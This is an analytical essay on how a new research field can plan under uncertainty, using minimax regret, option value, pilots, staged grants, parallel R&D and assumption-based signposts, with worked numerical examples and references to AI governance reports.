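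A field can also sort its research questions by scenario. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, groups most of its roughly 400 questions under four possible responses to advanced AI: an internationally coordinated halt, a US government project to dominate the technology, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. A separate group of questions, including some on trends in computing costs, would be useful in many scenarios, so a young field could reasonably start there. The agenda recommends the halt and describes the other three responses as unacceptably dangerous, so its sorting method is safer for other planners to reuse than its scenarios.

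### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, sets out a method called robust decision making for testing a plan against more futures than a committee could discuss. Analysts build a simple computer model of how the plan produces results and run it through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning a probability to any of them. They look for conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run it again. Then they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another plan to be better.

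The invented field's roadmap is simple enough to test by hand. Suppose the breakthrough may come at the end of any year from 1 to 20, and the field may lose 0, 20, 40 or 60 per cent of its budget after year 3, giving 80 possible futures. The plan succeeds if the first major piece of advice is ready before the breakthrough. With full funding, the advice is ready at the end of year 10, after seven years of work beyond stage one. If the budget falls by 40 per cent, that work takes 7/0.6, or 11.7 years.

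In the revised plan in the table, the researchers who set the agenda write the advice themselves instead of waiting for new graduates and centres. This shortens the work after stage one from seven years to four.

| Budget lost after year 3 | Original plan: advice ready | Successes out of 20 | Revised plan: advice ready | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | 10 | Year 7 | 13 |
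| 20% | Year 11.8 | 9 | Year 8 | 12 |
| 40% | Year 14.7 | 6 | Year 9.7 | 11 |
| 60% | Year 20.5 | 0 | Year 13 | 7 |
| All 80 futures | | 25 | | 43 |

The original plan fails in 55 futures. In 50 of these, either the breakthrough comes within ten years or the budget falls by 60 per cent. The revision removes 18 failures. Of the 37 that remain, 28 have a breakthrough in the first seven years. The field could deal with most of these 28 by publishing a short guide for officials at the end of year 2, which would be ready before the breakthrough in all but eight of them.

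Succeeding in 25 of 80 futures doesn't mean a 31 per cent chance of success, because nobody has claimed that the 80 are equally likely. If the range went up to year 40, the same plan would look much better. The model also treats all advice as equally good, which overstates how well the revised plan does. The field can still use the short description of the plan's failures by showing it to a funder or an expert and asking how likely those failures are.

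### Three plans and three futures

The field also needs to know how well each plan does, because a large success is worth more than a narrow one. Suppose it is choosing between three plans. The sequential plan follows the original stages. The sprint cuts doctoral training and spends the money on quick tests and advice. The mixed plan does some of both from the start. The scores below are invented, and the figures in brackets are regrets, which measure how far each plan's score falls below the best score for that future.

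| Plan | Steady progress | Early breakthrough | Loss of political support | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 100 (0) | 20 (60) | 40 (20) | 60 |
| Sprint | 50 (50) | 80 (0) | 40 (20) | 50 |
| Mixed | 80 (20) | 60 (20) | 60 (0) | 20 |

One rule for choosing without probabilities is to pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which decision theorists call minimax regret. Under this rule, the mixed plan is best. A more cautious rule is to pick the plan with the highest worst score. This is also the mixed plan, whose worst score is 60, compared with 40 for the sprint and 20 for the sequential plan.

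A planner who is willing to state probabilities can calculate each plan's expected value by multiplying its score in each future by the chance of that future and adding the results. If the chances are 70, 10 and 20 per cent, the sequential plan scores 80, the mixed plan 74 and the sprint 51. If they are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the mixed plan scores highest with 70, followed by the sequential plan with 65 and the sprint with 55.

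The two sets of probabilities fall on either side of a threshold. If *b* is the chance of an early breakthrough, *l* is the chance of losing political support, and only one of the three futures happens, the mixed plan has a higher expected value than the sequential plan whenever 3*b* + 2*l* is greater than 1. With a 20 per cent chance of losing support, the mixed plan is better if the chance of an early breakthrough is above 20 per cent. The field therefore only has to agree on whether the chance of an early breakthrough is above or below that figure.

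Even that may be too much to ask. In the earlier example, one expert gave a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough before year 8 and the other gave 70 per cent. If both accept a 20 per cent chance of losing political support, the expected scores are as follows.

| Chance of an early breakthrough | Sequential | Sprint | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 49.5 | 75 |
| 37.5% (their average) | 58 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
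| 70% | 32 | 69 | 62 |

Neither expert would choose the mixed plan if deciding alone. But by their own estimates, they would lose 9 and 7 points by accepting it, compared with 34.5 and 37 by accepting each other's favourite. If members of a field can't settle their disagreement, they have a good reason to compromise here, and they can do so without pretending that the average is anyone's real opinion.

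### Does minimising regret give up too much?

Toby Ord thinks that planning to avoid regret is a mistake. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the career advice charity 80,000 Hours (2026), he says that people considering long projects, such as his five-year book, ask themselves whether they might end up feeling "like a chump". He adds, "There's no textbook on rationality that says that's how we should make our decisions." The charity's summary of the interview lists planning to avoid regret among 14 common errors.

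Ord is talking about an emotion, whereas minimax regret compares results, and decision theory textbooks do discuss it. Still, a similar objection applies to the rule, because it does not use probabilities. At probabilities of 70, 10 and 20 per cent, choosing the mixed plan gives up 6 points of expected value. If steady progress were 98 per cent likely and the other two futures 1 per cent each, the mixed plan would give up 19 points, and the rule would still select it.

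Another weakness of the rule is that adding a bad plan can change which of the other plans it picks. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that stakes everything on an early breakthrough and scores 10, 140 and 10. The best score for an early breakthrough is now 140, so the mixed plan's regret there rises from 20 to 80 and the sprint's from 0 to 60. The fourth plan's own largest regret is 90. Minimax regret now picks the sprint, although neither the sprint nor the mixed plan has changed. A committee that uses the rule should therefore be careful about which plans it includes in the table.

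Limiting the largest regret is a sensible way to decide when respectable estimates of 3*b* + 2*l* fall both above and below 1, because expected value then gives no single answer. The usual defence of this approach is broader: nobody knows the probabilities, so a rule that needs them is useless. That is only partly convincing, because a planner who chooses the mixed plan over the sequential one is acting as if 3*b* + 2*l* were greater than 1, even if nobody has written the numbers down. Someone who is sure that it is well below 1 has no good reason to choose the mixed plan.

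Ord's advice also conflicts with the minimax regret rule less than it seems to. He is thinking of long projects that would do 10 or even 100 times as much good as the short-term alternative. If the sequential plan scored 1,000 under steady progress instead of 100, the mixed plan's regret there would be 920, and the rule would favor the sequential plan too. The two approaches conflict mainly when the plans' scores are fairly close, as in the original table, so choosing the wrong plan would matter less.

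Ord also supports preparing for several futures. He compares governments to a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, so that it uses the extra time if the eruption comes late. He recommends doing both because he thinks both dates are credible, and his argument doesn't depend on a regret rule.

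### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

We can't tell from Shell's experience whether the scenarios helped, since nobody knows what its managers would have done without them. Experiments can compare people who use scenarios with people who don't. In an experiment with students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made them less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded and improved the quality of their decisions. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked practitioners to judge long-range investments. After working through a scenario, the practitioners tended to rate an investment higher if it would be useful in that scenario and lower if it wouldn't. Those who used several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible options.

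The results are encouraging but modest. Both experiments measured judgements during or soon after an exercise, so neither could show that an organisation did better ten years later. A preference for flexibility is an improvement only if the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks. The practitioners' reaction to a single scenario is a little worrying, because a story about a possible future is not evidence that it will happen.

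A published scenario can also be compared with later events. The Centre for Future Generations was roughly right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. But its Plateau scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, and that has not happened. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), a 2026 list from the US think tank Institute for Progress, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. Most of the set's ten endings have to be wrong, so one wrong scenario hardly counts against it. But the error does suggest that scenarios about AI need replacing every year or so, and this set took about eight months to make.

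### Persuasive stories and shared mistakes

Detail makes a story easier to imagine, and people often mistake that for likelihood. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that people may judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, although a story can never be more probable than any of its parts. Plateau's second ending depends on at least six events: the large training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, outsiders remove its safeguards, hacking surges, hackers break into thousands of American servers, and three major powers pass matching laws. If each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 12 per cent, much lower than the story makes it seem.

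Pairing the endings makes readers less likely to believe that either was inevitable, because they see the same scenario lead to both a quiet recovery and a wave of cybercrime. The centre also admits that it chose its scenarios partly because they are thought-provoking. That suits a workshop, but it means planners cannot judge how likely the scenarios are from their number or vividness.

A mistake that all the scenarios share is harder to notice. The centre's rules for discarding combinations are assumptions built into every remaining scenario. One rule removes any future in which the US and Chinese governments escalate their rivalry over AI before AI can greatly speed up AI research, on the grounds that AI would probably not become a national security priority without such gains. But a government might start a race because it fears that the other side is about to achieve those gains. Another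 rule, taken literally, removes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everybody else, unless there is an international agreement.

The Centre for Future Generations left out the case where powerful models are freely downloadable but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That may be a fair choice for a short report. However, anyone who tested a ban on such models against the Centre's set of futures would find that the ban prevented harm whenever the models existed, because the set excludes the cases in which a ban would only do damage.

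The invented field's table has a similar gap. It includes an early breakthrough and a loss of political support but no future with both, although one could easily cause the other. Before relying on such a table, the field could ask someone who dislikes the plan to add a column. It could also check whether the preferred plan still works under a few of the discarded combinations. Neither step will reveal a future that nobody has imagined, and some events are too rare for any scenario team to judge well.

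### What makes an action low-regret?

An action that turns out reasonably well in every future would spare planners much of this trouble. The 23 recommendations from Fist and colleagues at the think tank are meant to work this way. They address the possibility that AI systems will soon do most AI research, which the researchers consider uncertain but worth preparing for. Each measure must target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never arrives. It must also avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

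These are sensible criteria, but only the one about cost deals directly with regret, and it covers only the future in which the danger doesn't arrive. A low-cost policy can cause great regret if the danger is real and the policy is far too weak. Suppose a mild policy costs 1 point and prevents 5 points of harm if the danger is real, while a strong one costs 30 and prevents 100. If there is no danger, the mild policy's regret is 1 and the strong policy's is 30. If there is danger, the mild policy has a net benefit of 4 points and the strong one 70, so the mild policy's regret is 66. The strong policy has the smaller maximum regret, even though most people would call the mild one low-regret.

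Fist and colleagues have a partial answer. Their measures are meant to prepare the government to move researchers and computing power away from the riskiest work if AI crosses an agreed threshold. They also fear that an unprepared government would respond to public anger with badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. The mild policy is worth more than the 5 points in the example if it makes that stronger action possible, and less if politicians treat it as a substitute.

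Some of the recommendations fit the label better than others. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, at least $84 million a year, a sum the think tank had previously proposed for 184 staff. The government will need to understand AI whether or not AI automates research, so most of this money would be useful in either future. Another would set up a consortium to develop ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are being used. Barely 50 people work on this, by some optimistic measures. The work may be wasted if no country ever wants an agreement, but it would take little money, and nobody could develop the technology in a few weeks if a crisis made an agreement possible.

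Other items depend more on disputed beliefs. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish more about what drives AI progress, and argue that leading companies in the United States and China mostly know it already. If that is wrong, nobody can take the information back. The same group also wants American intelligence analysts who study Chinese technology to have access to all the raw intelligence on that subject, which would make a leak more damaging. And they want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time and bargaining power. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that racing between countries makes the main risks worse. Someone who accepts that view would expect that, in the futures that matter most, they would regret a policy of staying ahead.

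The two documents disagree on much, but both call for better ways to verify what other countries are doing with AI. When people with such different views agree on an action, that is fairly good evidence that it is low-regret, and better evidence than a list written by people who share one view. The invented field could use the same test. It could ask the expert who gives a 5 per cent chance of an early breakthrough and the one who gives 70 per cent to each list what they would fund, then start with the items on both lists.

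Some useful spending will fail this test. Both lists would probably include teaching students experimental design, but the expert who gives 5 per cent might well leave out the $500,000 a year for early draft advice, which is the field's hedge.

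## When is it worth paying to keep options open?

The invented field can go ahead with any work that both experts would fund. Large commitments that only one of them would make, such as a centre devoted to a single method, are harder to decide on. The field may not have to settle the argument, because it can sometimes put off the decision until it knows more. The gain from being able to do this is called option value. Waiting usually has drawbacks too, so the field needs some way to weigh them against that gain.

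### From wild land to factories

Economists first worked out the value of keeping options open for decisions about land, in Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and in an article by Claude Henry the same year. Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A government can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again in the next period. It can't undo development, and it won't know the benefits of either choice until the next period. Analysts, including Fisher by his own admission, commonly compared only the average benefits of each choice. This undervalues preservation, because a government that waits can still develop the land if the benefits turn out to justify it.

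With E standing for expected value, the gain is:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The first is never smaller than the second, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic example, a firm can build a factory at a cost it cannot recover, and the product's price may rise or fall next year. The chance to build resembles a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so a factory that would make money on average may still be worth postponing. Under the rule Bernanke gives in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical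 Investment* (1980), a firm should invest once waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain.

Waiting has option value only if three conditions hold. The commitment must be hard to reverse, since otherwise planners could make it now and undo it later. Planners must expect to learn something useful, or waiting just loses time. And they must still be able to act once they learn it.

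Some evidence suggests that businesses behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity, and found that it explained the size and timing of the investments well. But mine owners can look up the price of copper every day, whereas nobody publishes the value of a research method, so a field will usually have to pay to find out.

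### A centre for one method

Suppose the invented field is considering a $10 million centre built around one method of testing the technology. There is a 60 per cent chance that the method lasts, which would make the centre worth $16 million. If a new method overtakes it, the centre will be worth $2 million. The centre's average value is therefore $10.4 million, so building now gains $0.4 million on average.

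The field could instead spend $1 million on a pilot that reveals whether the method will last, and build the centre only if it will. If the delay reduces the centre's value by a tenth, a successful centre is worth $14.4 million, which is $4.4 million more than it costs to build. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is $2.64 million, or $1.64 million after paying for the pilot. This is about four times the expected gain from building now, because the field avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing $8 million on a centre that nobody needs.

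If the delay reduces the value by 30 per cent, a successful centre is worth $11.2 million, and the pilot loses $0.28 million on average. In general, if delay reduces the value by a share *d*, the pilot gains an average of 0.6 × (16(1 − *d*) − 10) − 1 = 2.6 − 9.6*d* million dollars. The pilot is better than building now if *d* is below about 23 per cent.

| Value lost through delay | Build now | Pilot first |
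|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 million | $2.60 million |
| 10% | $0.40 million | $1.64 million |
| 20% | $0.40 million | $0.68 million |
| 30% | $0.40 million | –$0.28 million |

Delay reduces the centre's value, partly because a breakthrough may come before the centre has done any good. If the total loss is a tenth of the remaining value each year, the pilot can last almost two and a half years before building now becomes the better choice. If the loss is a fifth each year, the pilot can last about 14 months.

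Two traditions in economics differ on the most the field should pay for a pilot. With a delay that costs a tenth, Arrow and Fisher's measure is $2.64 million, which is what a field that has already decided to wait would gain from learning whether the method will last. Dixit and Pindyck's measure also subtracts the $0.4 million the field gives up by not building now, which leaves $2.24 million. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they measure related but different things. The second figure is the right limit here, because a pilot that cost more would be worse than building now.

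A real pilot can be wrong. If this one gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever case was true, its expected gain would fall from $1.64 million to $0.46 million, barely more than the expected gain from building now. At 79 per cent, the two gains would be equal. A pilot that shows only that the method works today could easily be less accurate than that, because the question is whether the method will still matter in five years. Before paying $1 million for a pilot, planners should write down which result would stop them from building, because if they can't name one, the pilot will only delay the project.

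The case for waiting also depends on how much the centre would be worth if the method failed. If the centre could switch to another method and still be worth $5.1 million or more, rather than $2 million, the field should build at once. Paying for equipment and staff that can do several jobs may therefore be a good alternative to waiting.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

The word "irreversible" is imprecise. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on effective altruism, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A choice is more reversible the more its effects would fade if people stopped supporting it, and the more people could undo the rest if they tried. By that standard, the decision to construct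 a building is often easier to reverse than the choice of a name.

A field's name is hard to change once other people use it. 80,000 Hours says in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* that it would struggle to abandon the term "effective altruism" even if it came to dislike the term. The people who choose a name may also lose control of it. Schummer and Baird (2004) write in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* that the word "nanotechnology" was almost unknown around 1990, but by 2004 nearly all the natural and engineering sciences were doing something under that label. The *2016 IRG 1 Final Report*, from a research group on the history of nanotechnology, notes that some cynics suggested nanotechnology was mostly a new way to get research funding. A broad name attracts people and money, but it may no longer describe the founders' own work.

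A field's founding institution and first hires influence it for decades, partly through what they write. Early hires at the Kennedy Institute wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook available when medical schools began to require medical ethics courses. Generations of students learned to think in terms of its four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. The early bioethicists also tended to be more religious and more cautious about new medical techniques than doctors. Muehlhauser notes that bioethicists now hold a wider range of views, but the founders' influence on the law has lasted. Whether someone wishes the founders had waited will depend on whether they share the founders' views.

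A field can form an alliance quickly, but the effects on its reputation are slow to fade. When FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged its chief executive with fraud, the scandal damaged the reputation of causes he had said he wanted to help, including those that had never received his money. Political alliances carry a similar risk. If a field works with only one party and that party loses an election, the field can't credibly claim to have been neutral.

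Public predictions and recommendations can be just as persistent. Early on, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. It has since said several times that most people should not do it, but many people still think it is the charity's main advice. Most people pay very little attention to a small organisation, and journalists often rely on earlier coverage, so a correction reaches few of those who heard the original claim. A young field that publicly predicts a breakthrough within five years may have the same trouble correcting that impression if the breakthrough doesn't come.

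The invented field can make most of these choices more tentatively at first, though it usually loses some attention or loyalty by doing so.

| Choice | A more reversible first step | What the field gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A plain working title for the first two years | A label that is easy to remember |
| Founding institution | A three-year agreement with a host university | Some of the host's commitment |
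| Political alliance | Joint work with both parties on one narrow question | Help from a party that wants loyal allies |
| First hires | Visiting posts of a year or two | Candidates who need a secure job |
| Public prediction | A range of dates, with a date for revising it | Headlines |

Steps that keep options open are most valuable when a field is new, because researchers know the least then and a single decision can still change the field's direction. A bad conference or foolish prediction does less harm to an established discipline.

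### Staged grants and short leases

A pilot keeps the field from building too early, but it delays the work. A staged grant pays for the first part of the work straight away and releases the rest after a review. Suppose the field starts the centre now with $3 million for staff and general equipment. A year later, it adds $7 million if the method looks likely to last. Otherwise, it closes the centre and recovers nothing. If the field learns as much in the first year as it would from a pilot, it has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $6 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $3 million, for an expected gain of $2.4 million. The staged grant is better than the pilot because a successful centre opens on time.

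Staging quickly loses its advantage if it makes the centre worse. Good researchers may refuse a job that could end after a year, and those who accept may choose safe projects that produce something in time for the review. If these problems reduce a successful centre's value by more than about 8 per cent, the pilot is better than staging, and above about 21 per cent, building at once is better than staging too. Researchers in language processing had similar complaints about funders who wanted quick benchmark results.

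A short lease is a less ambitious way to keep options open. Suppose renting space instead of buying it costs $1 million more if the centre stays open but saves $3 million if it closes early. With a 40 per cent chance of closing, renting saves $0.6 million on average, which raises the gain from building now to $1 million. Buying is better if the chance of closing is below 25 per cent. A lease has fewer hidden drawbacks than a staged grant because it needs no review and doesn't make the researchers' jobs less secure.

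### Several methods at once

The field can also work on more than one method until it finds out which is best. The economist Richard Nelson studied this strategy at RAND for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that the case for it is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

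Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel R&D. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. After building several prototypes, the Air Force picks a good design if there is one.

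The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting, which is Nelson's assumption about the cost of delay.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
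| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is, on average, quicker and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves $12 million on average. If delay matters as well as money, building three is best.

Scherer added a strategy that Nelson had not considered, which is to build prototypes one at a time and stop at the first good design. This is the cheapest strategy and the slowest. Compared with building two prototypes at once, it saves $7.6 million but takes about 15 months longer, so it is better only if each month of delay costs less than about $510,000. In Scherer's wider calculations, parallel work is most worthwhile when success would be very valuable and any single approach is likely to fail.

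It was worth paying to keep options open when developing the atomic bomb. In 1942 American officials supported five ways of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One of the two favourites in December 1941 was the centrifuge, which proved intractable at the time, so officials who had backed a single method might well have chosen the wrong one. This is a famous success, though, and Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely people pursue several methods in parallel.

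The invented field has less at stake. Suppose it has two possible methods, each with a 60 per cent chance of lasting, and a pilot of each costs $1 million. Running both pilots at once and building a centre for a method that lasts gains $1.70 million on average, hardly more than the $1.64 million from a single pilot. Running the second pilot only if the first fails gains $1.95 million, even though the extra delay loses another tenth of the value. Running one at a time is better because a pilot is expensive compared with what a successful centre would add, and the first method has a fairly good chance of lasting.

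Both calculations assume that the methods fail independently, but often they don't. BERT and its successors, for example, displaced many different language-processing methods at once. Before paying for a second method, the field should ask whether one breakthrough could make both obsolete. If so, the field may do better to fund an approach from another discipline, even if that approach looks less promising.

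### The case against waiting

Someone else may make the decision while the field is still gathering information. Hospital ethics committees, another example from bioethics, spread quickly. In the early 1980s a few American hospitals had tried them, and they seemed to reduce the distress caused by disorganised decisions. A presidential commission then encouraged other hospitals to set them up and published a model bill. In a survey published in 1983, 4.3 per cent of hospitals had a committee, and by 1985, according to the historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, 60 per cent did. A group that had waited for better evidence would have found that most hospitals already had a committee. The early trials were something like a pilot, so it helps to run pilots before anyone asks for the results.

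Waiting can also block other people. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who didn't start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, and in some cases the existing group soon became inactive. If the invented field announces that it may build a centre, another university might drop its own plan, even though the centre may never be built. The field could avoid this by keeping the pilot quiet, or by announcing a date after which others should assume that it won't build the centre.

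As with two-year grants, flexibility for the field can leave its students unable to plan. If a five-year course closes in year 2, a student who moved to another city for it bears most of the harm. A fair comparison counts that harm too, no matter who suffers it.

Some questions can't be answered by waiting, and for these a small start is better than a long study. Researchers won't learn whether officials want their advice until they give some, or whether they can work together until they share a project.

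### Which problems can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider an extreme case of waiting for better information. They think AI that can replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This would bring new weapons, new ways to seize power and disputes about resources in space, among other problems. Some people who expect such rapid progress think the only urgent job is to make AI safe, because safe and very capable AI could then solve everything else.

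MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand is useful only until then. They think advanced nanotechnology will probably come late, so they see little value in preparing for it now beyond having a few people who understand it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why other work can't wait. Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. Some opportunities close early, as when governments set rules that last. The last major international agreement on outer space has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expect new ones by around 2027. Treaties, elections and human training also take years, however good the AI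 is. Some early work would also make AI useful sooner, such as collecting good data or changing rules that stop officials from using it.

Waiting can also rule out agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are competing to build very capable AI. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them, so both could gain from agreeing to share. Once one has won, it has no reason to make that agreement. More information never hurts a single decision-maker, as in Arrow and Fisher's model, but it can hurt when several people have to agree. In the invented field, two groups with rival methods might agree before the pilots that the winning method's centre will hire researchers from both groups. After the pilots, the winners would have much less reason to agree.

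These are arguments rather than measurements, and some of the facts behind them are hard to check. The claim about new agreements on space, for example, rests mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and compare it to buying home insurance before there is smoke under the door. That is fair for a draft rule or a review of how officials buy software, but less convincing for training people and founding centres, which cost the invented field $40 million.

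Their criteria give the invented field fairly clear answers for most of its work.

| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed tests of every current version of the technology | Mostly | Better tools may do this faster, and the results soon go out of date |
| Detailed technical standards | Yes, unless a law is close | Later evidence will be much better |
| Rules for reporting accidents | No | An early law could set the pattern, and the rules depend little on technical details |
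| Doctoral training | No | Students need five years |
| An agreement between rival groups | No | It becomes harder once one method has won |
| A centre for one method | Unclear | It takes years to staff, but the method may not last |

The criteria identify why delay would be harmful, but not how much would be lost. The centre's slow start is a reason to begin it now, but almost everything worth doing in a new field is slow, and 40 researchers can't begin everything in year 1. The field could estimate how much would be lost by delaying the centre a year, and compare that with the 23 per cent at which the pilot stops being worthwhile.

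The field could also divide the centre into parts. Staff who can work on any method take longest to find and would be useful in either case, so the field could hire them now. Equipment that works with only one method can wait, especially if a supplier can deliver it within a few months. This works like the staged grant, with the $7 million held back until the evidence is good enough, and the field has to decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

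## What should tell a field to change course?

The invented field has held back $7 million of its centre's budget until it has enough evidence that the method will last. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, who will look for it and what will happen when they find it. A signpost is an observable sign that one of the plan's assumptions is failing. A trigger is a value of that signpost, set in advance, at which an agreed action begins. For example, a funder's late decision is a signpost, and a delay of 60 days is a trigger if everyone has agreed what to do at that point.

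### Starting from the assumptions

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when current trends had become a poor guide to the future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents it as a way to strengthen an existing plan and divides it into five steps.

Planners begin by listing the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. The Army cared a great deal about this, but the assumption was not important in this sense because the Army would have operated in much the same way alone. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would work, and it made little sense if they didn't. *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book by Dewar, uses the term "load-bearing"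 for such assumptions. The hardest ones to find are those nobody has written down. RAND's team found 23 assumptions of all kinds in the doctrine, eight of them implicit, by reading the documents and talking to their drafters.

The second step is to ask which important assumptions a plausible event could break within the planning period. To stop people from extrapolating, RAND asked 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. The first step requires knowledge of the organisation, but Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at the second.

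For each assumption that is both important and vulnerable, planners then choose signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, or occasionally to make it fail if that would be better. Hedging actions are preparations in case it fails.

Shell's planning shows how these fit together. The company was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field, which would pay only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas from the Soviet Union, and better relations could end that limit. Shell's planners identified reformers who might come to power, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Their signpost came in 1985, when Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow. Shell had already hedged by cutting the platform's cost and declining to buy other oil companies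 at high prices. It later bought oil reserves at half their earlier price. This account comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, and nobody has counted the signposts that Shell chose badly.

A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. People at an Army workshop imagined a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but could not find a single event that would prove it was happening. One peacekeeping mission would prove little, and people could still disagree after several.

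Only some actions can wait for a signpost. Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be any warning and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to act. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the action would still help after the assumption had failed. The invented field still can't delay doctoral training, since no warning will come five years ahead. A funder may leave without notice, but a hiring freeze takes only a day, so the field can wait until the funder leaves. Advice on a new law can partly wait. Suppose a law passes two years after its first committee hearing, and the field needs four years to write its advice from scratch and six months to update a draft. It should write the draft now and update it when the hearing takes place.

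Only five of the field's twelve assumptions need a signpost, because only those five are both important and vulnerable. An example of one that doesn't is the assumption that neighbouring disciplines take the field's questions seriously, since the plan would hardly change if it failed.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first agenda's questions still matter | How many of 20 unpublished problems an outside system can solve | 10 of the 20 | Approve no new theses on those questions until a review, held within 60 days | Research director |
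| Funders keep paying | Dates of renewal decisions | A funder of a quarter of the budget is 60 days late | Stop hiring and keep the reserve for doctoral students | Finance director |
| Governments haven't settled the main rules | Progress of bills | A committee schedules a hearing | Two researchers update the draft advice | Head of policy |
| Officials want outside advice | Replies to briefings | Three briefings in a row lead to no meeting | Ask former officials why, and offer something narrower | Head of policy |
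| The breakthrough still lies ahead | Reports from independent testers | Two testers with different methods find the same new ability | Four researchers move to urgent tests and advice for a year | Director |

The numbers in the table are guesses, and the field should expect to change them. Naming one person for each row is important because a signpost assigned to everyone can easily go unwatched.

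### Plans with a sell-by date

Assumption-based planning shows when a plan is in trouble but gives less guidance on what should replace it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a way to put the possible replacements in order. It starts from the adaptation tipping point, at which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when this happens, called the action's sell-by date, differs between scenarios and only has to be roughly right, such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

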